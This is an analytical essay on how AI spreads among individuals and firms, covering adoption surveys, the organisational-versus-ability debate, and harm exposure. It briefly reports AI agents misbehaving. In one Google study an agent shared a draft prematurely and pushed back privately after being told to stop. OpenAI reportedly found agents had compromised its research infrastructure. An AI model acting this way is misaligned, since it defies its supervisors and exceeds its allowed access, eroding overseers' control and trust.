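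Takeover times don't distinguish a substitute from a new capability either. A logistic curve fitted to the figures for use outside work gives a takeover time of about ten years if everyone eventually uses AI, and about six if 70% do. Synthetic detergent, a substitute, took 11 years, and a typical new product in the Bass model takes 9.5. The ten-year curve also implies that 10% of people were using generative AI outside work in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so the real takeover time will probably be shorter.

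### What would tell the two apart

The simplest way to find out whether people use a chatbot as a substitute or for something new is to ask them, soon after a conversation, what they would have done without it. Bick and colleagues ask workers how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. That question assumes the work would have been done anyway, so every use looks like a substitute. Allowing the answer "I would not have done it" would be a small change. People are poor judges of what they would have done, but their answers could then at least distinguish substitution from new activity.

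Outages could be used to check those answers. When ChatGPT goes down for a few hours, questions people would otherwise have typed into a search engine should show up there again, and questions they ask only because ChatGPT exists should disappear. Some people would switch to a rival chatbot or wait until the next day, so the best outages to study would be long ones that affected several chatbots at once.

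To test whether AI gives people health advice they could not otherwise get, researchers would need the number of health messages sent to chatbots per resident at different distances from a clinic. If it does, the rate should rise with distance, after allowing for age, income and internet access. Researchers would also need to know when people search the web about the same symptoms. If seven in ten of those searches also take place outside clinic hours, the timing of chatbot questions is not evidence of a new capability.

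The most direct test would be to plot a separate adoption curve for each use. OpenAI already sorts messages into 53 kinds of task and knows when each account first tried each one, so it could publish the share of users who have tried each task by months since they joined. Researchers could then classify the tasks by what people would otherwise have done, preferably before seeing the curves, and compare how fast substitutes and new capabilities spread among people who had the same chatbot at the same price.

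## How firms have taken up AI, and for what

Firms have taken up AI later than individuals, who can easily stop using a chatbot they dislike. A firm that wants its staff to use one has to buy licences, protect confidential data and make somebody responsible for mistakes. By late 2026, a quarter of American businesses used AI, while more than half of working-age adults already used it at home.

### Counting firms, workers and hours

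Estimates of the share of American firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 range from 18% to about 70%, largely because researchers counted different things. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any of their functions in the past two weeks, and counts every firm equally regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses extra questions that about 117,000 businesses answered that winter. It reports that 18% used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by their number of employees. The 70% figure comes from a survey of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, described in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that 18% of firms and 41% of workers use AI, while 78% of the labour force works for a firm that has adopted it, including many people who don't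 use it themselves.

Three sources give later figures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports the Census Bureau's count for late 2026. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports the results of a Gallup poll. Nielsen, in *AI Use in the Real World*, summarises *Mind the Gap*, a working paper by economists who asked workers and firms in America and Europe the same questions.

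| What researchers counted in the United States | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI in the past two weeks | Late 2026 | 25% | Lichtenberg |
| Workers using generative AI for their job | Early 2026 | 43% | Nielsen |
| Employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% | Kemp |
| Employees using AI at work every day | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% | Kemp |
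| Working hours spent using AI | Early 2026 | 5.2% | Nielsen |

If the 5.2% is an average over all workers, the 43% who use AI spend about 12% of their working time with it, or just under five hours of a 40-hour week. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 9% of workers say AI saves them eight or more hours a week, and that this group accounts for more than half of all the hours saved. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they used AI for. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of that study (2026), in more than 40% of tasks at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it, but in fewer than 3% of tasks at least half of them do.

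Daily use is growing faster than occasional use. A year before Kemp's figures, 45% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily, according to HR Grapevine's *Gallup report sees uneven growth in workplace AI use* (2025). Daily users have therefore risen from 22% to 30% of all users.

Growth among firms is harder to interpret because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. Until then it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used a chatbot only for marketing could reasonably answer no. The share of firms reporting AI use rose from around 9% in mid-2025 to 18% that winter, and some of that increase must come from the new wording. The share has since risen from 18% to 25% with the question unchanged.

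Firms used to overestimate how quickly they would adopt AI. In the third quarter of 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study summarised by the trade news site TechInformed. Firms now underestimate their adoption, and the latest Census figure is 2.3 percentage points above what they predicted six months earlier.

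More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. Firm size matters too, though less than industry. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with 250 or more employees use AI. The consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap between large and small organisations for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. 40% of large organisations were scaling them up, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller ones stayed at 22%.

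### America and Europe

In the six European countries that *Mind the Gap* covers, an average of 32% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, 11 points below the American figure. Italy was lowest, at 26%. Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands were near 35%, but workers there used it for about half the share of their work hours that Americans did.

Price can't explain much of this, since a subscription costs about the same in Paris as in California. The economists attribute 55% of the gap to the kinds of jobs and firms each country has, because America has more graduates, more large firms and more people in industries that use AI heavily in every country. Most of the rest is associated with whether employers encourage their staff to use AI. Among workers without formal training in AI, 47% of those with an encouraging employer used it, compared with 10% of the others.

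Encouragement probably does not cause all of that 37-point difference. Some employers encourage AI because it was going to be useful in their work anyway. A law firm, for example, has more reason to promote a drafting tool than a roofing company does. Even so, employers plausibly act as gatekeepers, much as the British Treasury did for refrigerators.

### Profits have not followed

While AI use grew, the share of organisations in McKinsey's survey that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*, Tinkoff notes that 80% of the respondents said AI had improved their own productivity.

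AI can save workers time without raising their firm's profits. Users in *Mind the Gap* said that AI saved them 5.8% of their working week on average. In a firm of 100 people where 43 use it, that comes to about 2.3 hours a week each, or the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs in all. But the firm still has the same staff and the same wage bill, so it profits only if those 43 people use the time to produce something customers will pay for. They may instead do the same work with less hurry.

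Studies that measure output find modest gains. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026), testimony to a US Senate committee, describes a study of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, which estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. The economists predicted each European firm's adoption from that of comparable American firms, so that the estimate would not just reflect well-run firms choosing AI. Medium and large firms gained but the smallest did not, and gains were larger where firms also spent on software and training. Surveys of 25,000 Danish workers found average time savings of 2.8% and no measurable effect on pay.

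### What AI replaces at work

The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports the national results of a Census Bureau question about what AI had done to employees' tasks at firms that use it. AI had replaced a task done by an employee at 10.1% of these firms and had replaced existing software or equipment at 16.1%, while 51.5% chose "none of the above". About four times as many firms used AI to supplement employees' work as to replace it.

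Bonney and colleagues report from the same questions that 66% of AI-using firms use it only to augment tasks. Half of AI-using firms chose "none of the above", which is hard to reconcile with the 66% unless that figure excludes them. If it does, only about a third of all AI-using firms use it purely to augment tasks, and half see no effect on tasks. About 2% of American businesses had used AI to replace a task done by an employee, and 71% of those had replaced only a small number of tasks.

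"Augment" also covers both substitutes and new capabilities. A firm would tick "augment" both for an assistant that drafts letters a clerk would have written anyway and for one that lets the clerk answer letters in Polish for the first time.

Workers report replacement more often than firms do. The research group Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed Americans in July 2026 for *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). One in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Respondents most often named data analysis (7.1%). The firms' figure may be lower partly because whoever fills in the Census form may not know that a manager has stopped sending spreadsheets to a freelancer.

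Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index that uses records of what people type to separate conversations in which the user delegates a task from those in which the user works through it with Claude. On its consumer app, 49% of conversations were delegated and 47% collaborative in August 2025. By November, 45% were delegated and 52% collaborative. Businesses that had built Claude into their own software delegated far more often, in 77% of the August sample.

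Firms can delegate work to AI that nobody did before, so delegation is not in itself a sign of substitution, though it is often taken as one. Suppose a retailer's staff used to read one customer complaint in twenty, and a program now sends every complaint to Claude overnight. All of that use is delegated, but 19 in every 20 complaints would previously have gone unread.

### Work that would have gone undone

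Evidence that AI adds new work has to come from people who know what they would have done without it. In Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), a survey from March of that year, 21% of employed people who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks said they had started doing new tasks because of it. Epoch's example is a data analysis that would ordinarily require knowing how to code. In the same group, which is fairly small, 27% said AI had replaced some of their existing tasks. If about half of employed adults had used AI in the survey week, as half of all adults had, the people who said they had started new tasks make up roughly 5% of all workers.

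Other surveys give much higher figures. OpenAI's 2025 report on its business customers found that 75% of the workers it surveyed could complete tasks they previously could not. Those workers' employers had paid for the product, and the figure counts tasks workers had become able to do, whether or not they had started doing them regularly.

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. This included nice-to-have tools, such as interactive dashboards, and exploratory work that would have cost too much to do by hand. Most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Because they are unusually skilled users and work for the company that makes Claude, 27% is probably closer to the upper limit than to the average for 2025.

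Taken at face value, that means nearly three-quarters of AI-assisted work would have happened anyway, even among people with strong reasons to experiment. The added work may still matter more than its share suggests. A dashboard that nobody would otherwise have built could be worthless, or it could help a team notice a fault in its product.

Some of the work that AI adds is more of the same job. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* describes a poll of computer-based workers, paid for by the software firm Hubstaff, in which 46% of AI users said their employer had expected them to handle more since they started using AI. An accountant might now close twelve sets of books a month instead of ten, and the extra two would otherwise have gone to a colleague or not been done.

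### What self-reports can show

People can reliably report whether they used AI yesterday, but much less reliably how much it helped them. Rinehart describes a randomised trial from 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%. The trial was small and the tools are now old, but the programmers' error was in judging how long their work took, and newer tools may not improve that judgment.

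The wording of a question can also affect the answer. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) uses the same kind of question about extra hours as Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey, which makes every use look like a substitute. Asking people whether they have started new tasks makes AI look too much like a new capability, because jobs change over a year for many reasons and AI is an easy one to name.

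Business surveys have the added problem that one person answers for the whole firm and may not know what colleagues do. Some firms said that employees used AI when the firm itself had not adopted it, and others said the reverse. Only about 10% of the firms the Census Bureau approached answered its AI questions. Like surveys of personal use, business surveys also miss some AI built into ordinary software, as the Economic Innovation Group points out (EIG 2026). Predictions are even less reliable. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to cut their headcount within a year, but McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* found that 14% then reported a cut.

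Self-reports are more useful for comparisons, where the errors may partly cancel. If programmers and clerks overstate their savings to a similar degree, their answers still show which of them uses AI more. Self-reports cannot establish how much of a firm's AI use is substitution, because that depends on each person's guess about what they would have done that year without AI.

### Writing software

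Programming is the clearest case of fast uptake at work. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, released its assistant Copilot to the public in June 2022. Copilot suggested the next lines of code inside the editor programmers already used, and cost an individual $10 a month. In Stack Overflow's annual survey of programmers, 44% of respondents were using AI tools in 2023 and 62% in 2024. If every programmer eventually uses them, those two points give a k of 0.73 and a takeover time of six years, compared with 11 years for synthetic detergent. The respondents are volunteers, who may be keener on new tools than other programmers.

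Much of this use was substitution. Programmers already wrote code and could already look up what they did not know for free. The old way was good, but the assistant still spread quickly because its code was easy to check and individual programmers could start on their own, often before their employers had a policy. A programmer can run the new code and see within seconds whether it works, and many projects have automatic tests that catch a good share of the remaining errors. If a mistake gets through, the programmer can usually restore the previous version.

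Field experiments support firms' choice to use AI for software development. Rinehart reports that in three randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, developers with access to an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks.

Handing whole tasks to AI has been slower. By July 2026, 57% of workers who design computer systems or software used AI for that work, but only 10% said that it did all or nearly all of the task, which was still the highest share among the ten kinds of work in Epoch AI's survey. The most advanced users are increasing their use very quickly. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. A year of growth at that rate would multiply spending by about 4,000, so the growth must soon slow.

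### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are also a substitute, and one that passengers can easily switch to. The taxis use the same streets as other cars, and passengers order them by phone in the same way. But driverless taxis have spread far more slowly than coding assistants.

Google began its driverless car project in 2009. In 2015 one of its cars carried a passenger through Austin, Texas, with no driver. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, began charging for rides near Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with a safety driver on board, and opened fully driverless rides there to the general public in October 2020. It was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and more than 400,000 by early 2026, doubling every seven months. Even then, Uber handled about 700 trips and deliveries worldwide for every Waymo ride, though Waymo's share was much higher in the few cities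 where it operated.

The main difference from software is how long it takes to find out whether the product is good enough. Americans die in traffic at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. If the true death rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about exp(−rn). Setting that chance at 5% gives

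n = ln(20) / r = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to provide enough evidence about deaths. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes and simulations, which provide far more data, but then they have to persuade a regulator that these data predict deaths. A programmer can check a fix by rerunning the failing test, without having to persuade anyone.

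An error can also stop the whole service. In August 2023 California's regulators allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service in December 2024.

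As with chatbots, the measured speed of adoption depends on the start date. Driverless taxis took 15 years to reach 50,000 rides a week if we count from 2009, but little more than five if we count from the first paid rides in 2018. Five years is not slow compared with the 24 that energy technologies typically spent in their early phase.

### Which predictions about substitutes hold

The firm data fit the prediction that ready substitutes spread first. Among firms whose staff use generative AI, 85% use it for writing or editing and 50% to search for information, which staff can do on a computer within their existing jobs. Production, distribution and purchasing, where AI would have to connect to machines or suppliers, are among the business functions least likely to use it. Most firms that use AI have made no operational changes for it.

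The figures also fit the idea that substitution goes faster where nobody resists. Firms were more likely to have used AI to replace software or equipment (16.1%) than an employee's task (10.1%), and a firm can let a software subscription lapse without anyone objecting. But the difference is modest, and it may instead exist because AI is better at what the old software did.

AI has spread fastest in writing code and letters, which programmers and office workers already had adequate ways to do. This counts against the prediction that a substitute spreads more slowly when its predecessor is good. Firms with no plans to use AI most often say that it is "not applicable" to their business, and next most often that they don't know what it can do. The cost of switching is not their main reason. Early buyers of home computers also had trouble seeing a use for them, so part of the delay in firms looks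 more like the slow start of a new capability.

Profits have stayed flat while AI use has risen. The history of factory electrification would lead us to expect this if firms have so far fitted AI into old routines, but we would equally expect it if AI cannot yet do enough of the work.

The prediction about drop-in workers remains almost untested. If employers use AI to fill posts as people leave, they will not advertise those jobs, and Lichtenberg points out that Goldman Sachs's count of AI layoffs excludes jobs lost this way.

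## Whether slow uptake comes from organisations or from missing abilities

Americans use AI for only about 5% of their working hours, and researchers offer two explanations. One is that organisations are slow to change, as factory owners were slow to rebuild around the electric motor. The other is that AI still cannot do most of what employees do, and that employers would adopt it quickly if it could. A much better model released tomorrow would change little for years if organisations are the obstacle, but it could replace a lot of labour soon after its release if the obstacle is ability.

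### Organisations as the obstacle

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also a computer scientist, set out the first explanation in 2025. They divide technological progress into three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. During diffusion, the products spread as people and organisations change their habits to use them. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a laboratory breakthrough need not cause a jump in use.

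Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly in work where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most still relied on statistical methods that are decades old. Complex models are harder to test. For example, a tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That gave away the answer in past records, but it could not help a doctor who had not yet noticed anything wrong.

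Even where mistakes do little harm, Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays, because employees never write down much of what they know about their work. Each industry, and sometimes each firm, has to find out for itself how to use AI.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the same view of the pace, although they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. The economist Tyler Cowen similarly argues that economic effects will be slow because the remaining human steps limit the result more as AI becomes more productive. If discovering a drug takes two years and testing it takes eight, AI that makes discovery ten times faster shortens the total only from 10 years to 8.2.

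### Ability as the obstacle

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, rejects this explanation in *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025). He calls the talk of slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for models that cannot yet do the work. Companies hire people all the time, and Patel thinks an AI with human abilities would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes and pick up whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. Hiring it would also be less risky. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a poor choice does them a lot of harm, but they could copy an AI that had already proved itself.

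Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who thinks human-level AI should be compared with highly skilled, enterprising immigrants rather than with earlier machines. These immigrants join an economy immediately, and Byrnes says human-level AI could do whatever they do to manage that. An electric motor was little use until someone redesigned the factory, whereas a good new employee works out where they are useful, and some start a business of their own.

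On this view, a drop-in worker is the extreme case of a ready substitute and could replace staff at least as fast as they leave. Patel and Byrnes can therefore accept the whole history of factory electrification and still expect AI to replace workers quickly. Since employers have not replaced staff on that scale, Patel infers that no drop-in worker exists yet.

That inference is a sound reply to anyone who thinks today's AI could already fill most jobs, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think so. They point out that a model can score in the top tenth on the bar exam and still be far from able to practise law, because exams test what is easy to test. They disagree with Patel mainly about what would happen after AI became much better.

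Patel thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn to do that. But it would never be worth building a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. A human assistant learns such tasks from a few corrections. Patel expects that AI may need another five to ten years to learn that well.

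### Selling to firms, and what firms never write down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a position between the two when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He said that selling AI to a large organisation takes several stages, and that purchasing procedures take time even when firms shorten them. He thought that even "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for very advanced AI, would not be an infinitely compelling product, but he agreed that such AI did not exist yet. Purchasing procedures could explain a delay of months or perhaps a year or two, much less than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

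Anthropic's own annualised revenue grew quickly, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. This weakens one of Patel's arguments, that AI companies' revenue is four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars knowledge workers earn each year. Anthropic's revenue alone puts the gap closer to three. Revenue is also a poor measure of ability because it depends on price. If an AI did $50 of work for $1, replacing every knowledge worker would earn its maker only 2% of their wages.

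Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, described the problem of unwritten knowledge before Patel's essay appeared. In *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (2025), he retells a study by Ruthanne Huising of teams that mapped how their own company worked. The teams found processes whose output nobody used and semi-official ways of getting things done. The chief executive put his head on the table when a manager took him through one of the maps. Ordinary automation needs clear rules, so a firm like that would have to spend months working out what its rules were before it could automate much.

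Mollick also gives a reason why AI might avoid the problem. The computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that general methods with more computing power eventually beat programs with human knowledge built in, such as early chess programs. Sutton called this the bitter lesson. If it applies to offices too, a firm needs only to recognise a good sales report and supply enough examples, and the AI will find its own way to produce one. Mollick leaves open whether it does.

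Unwritten knowledge fits both explanations. The delay it causes would shrink if firms wrote everything down, and also if AI learned undocumented rules as human newcomers do, by watching and asking. It therefore makes little sense to divide the blame between firms and AI. It is more useful to ask which will change first, and AI seems more likely to. Developers release better models every few months, while firms have had decades to document their work and mostly haven't.

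### What stands between an AI and a vacancy

Suppose a firm wants an AI to fill a vacancy for an accounts clerk. If the AI is a drop-in substitute for a human clerk, the firm should be able to treat it like any new clerk.

*The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes a study in which Google researchers gave an AI agent the access that a colleague would have. They placed it on more than 20 real teams for five months, with its own account and permission to act without being asked. It got a lot of work done, but it also annoyed people. When someone casually asked about a colleague's poster, it shared the draft before the colleague was ready to show it. It contacted senior people about minor problems. When an engineering lead told it in a team channel to stop talking, it privately messaged the lead to ask them to take such feedback "offline". Because the teams had let the agent in, these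 failures look like missing ability, in this case a poor sense of how people treat one another.

Firms may have good reasons to refuse that much access. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company discovered that July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training models, then restored it with significant new restrictions. If the developer itself restricts its agents, an ordinary firm's caution is not just inertia.

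A firm usually comes to trust a clerk as the clerk handles small payments well and moves on to larger ones. Patel is right that a firm could test one copy of an AI and rely on the others. But the copies would share any flaw the test missed, and the developer would soon replace the model, so the firm would have to decide again how far to trust the new one.

If a clerk pays a false invoice, the employer bears the loss whether the clerk is a person or an AI. But a person can lose their job or go to prison for fraud, which gives them a reason to be careful. When an AI makes the mistake, the blame falls on the manager who chose it, so a cautious manager might turn down an AI that makes fewer mistakes than a human clerk. Greater ability would reduce this problem but not end it. A developer could reduce it more by promising to pay for its model's errors.

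The law affects how quickly AI can take over licensed jobs, such as a lawyer's but not an accounts clerk's. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on AI-enabled legal advice, as well as resistance to driverless cars that are already safer than human drivers. Better models would not remove such rules by themselves. Byrnes's comparison also works less well for licensed jobs, because even a highly skilled foreign surgeon usually has to satisfy a licensing body before operating, which can take years. Taken literally, the comparison predicts fast replacement in unlicensed work and slow replacement in medicine, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor say about safety-critical work.

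Finally, someone has to check the output. Let H be the time that a person needs to do a task, C the time they need to check the AI's attempt, and p the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the person does the whole task again whenever the AI fails, the expected time with AI is C + (1 − p)H. Delegating therefore saves time only if

C < pH

If an AI has a 50% chance of completing a three-hour task, checking its work has to take less than 90 minutes for delegation to save time. Expert work can need a great deal of checking. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

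An employer who wants to stop checking an AI's work needs the AI to be very reliable. If a day's work consists of ten tasks and mistakes on them are independent, an AI that gets each task right 95% of the time will finish only 60% of days without a mistake. At 99%, it will finish 90% of them without one. Until the AI is reliable enough to go unchecked, the firm needs reviewers, rules about what to delegate, and a way to find errors. Setting these up is slow organisational work, but the firm does it because the AI fails too often. Patel's explanation and Narayanan and Kapoor's are therefore less opposed than they look, and a lower error rate could speed up adoption even in firms that had changed nothing.

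### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's research staff are a good test of whether organisations or missing abilities slow uptake, because they don't face many of the usual organisational obstacles. They are keen on AI and work for the company that makes the model. If agents still fail there, missing abilities are the more likely reason.

In November 2026, OpenAI followed up its September post with estimates of how often agents completed the tasks researchers gave them without human intervention, grouped by how long the tasks would have taken a person. The table gives the success rates reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last column applies the rule C < pH, assuming that the shorter tasks typically take three hours and the longer ones six.

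| Time a person would need | When | Completed unaided | Longest check that still saves time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | March 2026 | 23% | 41 minutes |
| Two to four hours | October 2026 | 46% | 83 minutes |
| Four to eight hours | March 2026 | 13% | 47 minutes |
| Four to eight hours | October 2026 | 35% | 126 minutes |

Success also varied with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Both figures come from one research organisation whose staff were using much the same tools, so uneven ability seems a much more likely explanation for the gap than slow organisational change.

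The doubling between March and October is weaker evidence. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. If they learned to hand over only suitable tasks, the success rate would rise without any improvement in the model. That would be organisational learning of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take years. The 46% also covers only tasks that somebody thought worth delegating, so the share for all research tasks of that length is probably lower.

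Over the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they were asked about behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar weakness when they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. So some of the better evidence for missing abilities comes from people who stress organisational bottlenecks.

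OpenAI's researchers took up agents quickly, which supports Patel. At the start of 2026 the median researcher made only modest use of them. By mid-August the median was more than $600 a day at list prices, and by October it was $2,400, though part of the increase may reflect a shift to more expensive models. Use grew enormously within a year when agents were useful and little stood in the way. Few other firms could afford this at list prices, since $2,400 a day comes to about $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. Price is therefore another possible reason for slow uptake, and it has little to do with habits or ability.

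Organisations also matter. In October, agents at OpenAI ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI. Other firms can buy similar models but use them far less, partly because much of their work is harder to check than code. Mollick reports that executives at companies that use AI heavily keep describing a few teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive than a year ago. They say these teams finish projects that would have occupied dozens of people, while the rest of the company struggles to coordinate with them. Such large differences between teams that could use the same models suggest that the models' abilities are not the only limit. But these are executives' impressions, and the fast teams may have had work better suited to AI.

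### What would change each side's mind

If developers stopped improving AI tomorrow, what happened next would help show which explanation is right. Use would soon level off if missing abilities are the main obstacle, because firms would exhaust what current models can do. If organisations are the main obstacle, use and productivity would keep rising for a decade or more as firms learned. Some firms do keep the same model for a long time, so researchers could track whether they get more out of it each year.

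Patel should change his mind if an AI matched experienced employees in ordinary firms over several months, with the same access and at lower cost, and employers still declined to use it for unlicensed work. Slow uptake in medicine or law would be much weaker evidence, because licensing could explain it. Lower revenue than he expects would not be conclusive either, because competition could make AI labour very cheap.

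To change their forecast of slow diffusion, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to see employers replace staff on a large scale within a year or two of a model's release, without first redesigning the work. This would be stronger evidence if it happened in jobs where nobody can quickly check the output. If agents passed the open-ended research tests that they now fail, that alone should not change the forecast, because the theory already allows ability to be far ahead of use.

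New firms offer a test of Byrnes's comparison, since they have no old routines to defend and can hire an AI for a post that no person has held. If habit is holding AI back, firms founded since 2023 should need far fewer staff than older rivals in the same trade. If they employ just as many people, AI's abilities are probably the limit. If they manage with very few and take customers from the older firms, AI could replace workers quickly without any established firm learning to reorganise.

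## Which harms arrive early, and where

Patel and his critics disagree about how soon AI will do much more work than it does now. Many harms depend on the answer, because people mostly experience a technology's harms by using it. But a fraudster can do a lot of damage with AI when hardly anyone else uses it, and a developer's own agents can break into other companies' systems before the developer has sold them to anyone. A forecast of how AI will spread is therefore a good guide to the harms that come from wide use, but nearly useless for harms like these.

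### Counting exposure

Exposure is the amount of use, in user-years, during which a given harm can occur. Ten people who use a chatbot for a year add up to ten user-years, and so do 120 people who use one for a month. The harm to expect over a period is

harm = N × U × h × (1 − s)

N is the number of eventual users and U is the number of user-years per eventual user. The harm rate h is the amount of harm per user-year without safeguards, and s is the share of it that safeguards prevent. If use follows a logistic curve with steepness k and midpoint m, U is the area under the curve from launch to year T:

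U = (1/k) × ln[(1 + exp(k(T − m))) / (1 + exp(−km))]

A product with a takeover time of 4 years and a midpoint at year 3 has a growth rate k of 4.39/4, or about 1.10. Over its first five years, it accumulates ln(10/1.037)/1.10, or about 2.06, user-years per eventual user. A product with a takeover time of 20 years and a midpoint at year 12 has a k of 0.22 and accumulates about 0.57. If each product eventually has ten million users, one user-year in a thousand would lead to a serious harm without safeguards, and safeguards prevent half of those harms, the fast product would cause about 10,300 serious harms over five years and the slow one about 2,850.

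| Takeover time | Midpoint | Share using it after five years | User-years per eventual user in first five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Year 3 | 90% | 2.06 |
| 20 years | Year 12 | 18% | 0.57 |
| 4 years | Year 9 | 1% | 0.01 |

The last row shows a product that spreads quickly, but only after people have spent years finding out what it is for. Many new capabilities started this way. Such a product causes almost no harm in its first five years, and if it eventually has as many users as the slow one, its total exposure doesn't catch up until the twelfth year. Early harm can depend more on the date of the midpoint than on the takeover time.

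The slow product's figure of 0.57 is probably too high. A logistic curve never starts from zero, and this one puts the product at 7% of its eventual users on launch day. Those users account for more than half of the figure.

Estimating the harm rate takes as much care as estimating the adoption curve. A substitute's net harm is the harm it does minus the harm its predecessor did. If driverless taxis crash less often than the drivers they replace, their net harm rate is negative, and spreading them faster saves lives. A new capability has no predecessor whose harm can be subtracted, but people without it may also come to harm, such as someone with chest pain who has no one to ask for advice.

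User-years also don't distinguish brief use from sustained use. A thousand people who each use a tool for one day account for about as many user-years as three people who use it all year, but only the three are likely to lose a skill or become dependent on it.

### Jobs

Lost work is the best measured of the harms that occur only when AI has many users. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do. Economists call the jobs at the top of such rankings AI-exposed, a sense of "exposed" that is unrelated to user-years.

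The sample shows no widespread loss of jobs. Employment grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the most exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89 instead of the 110 there would be if employment had kept pace with the other occupations. That is a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

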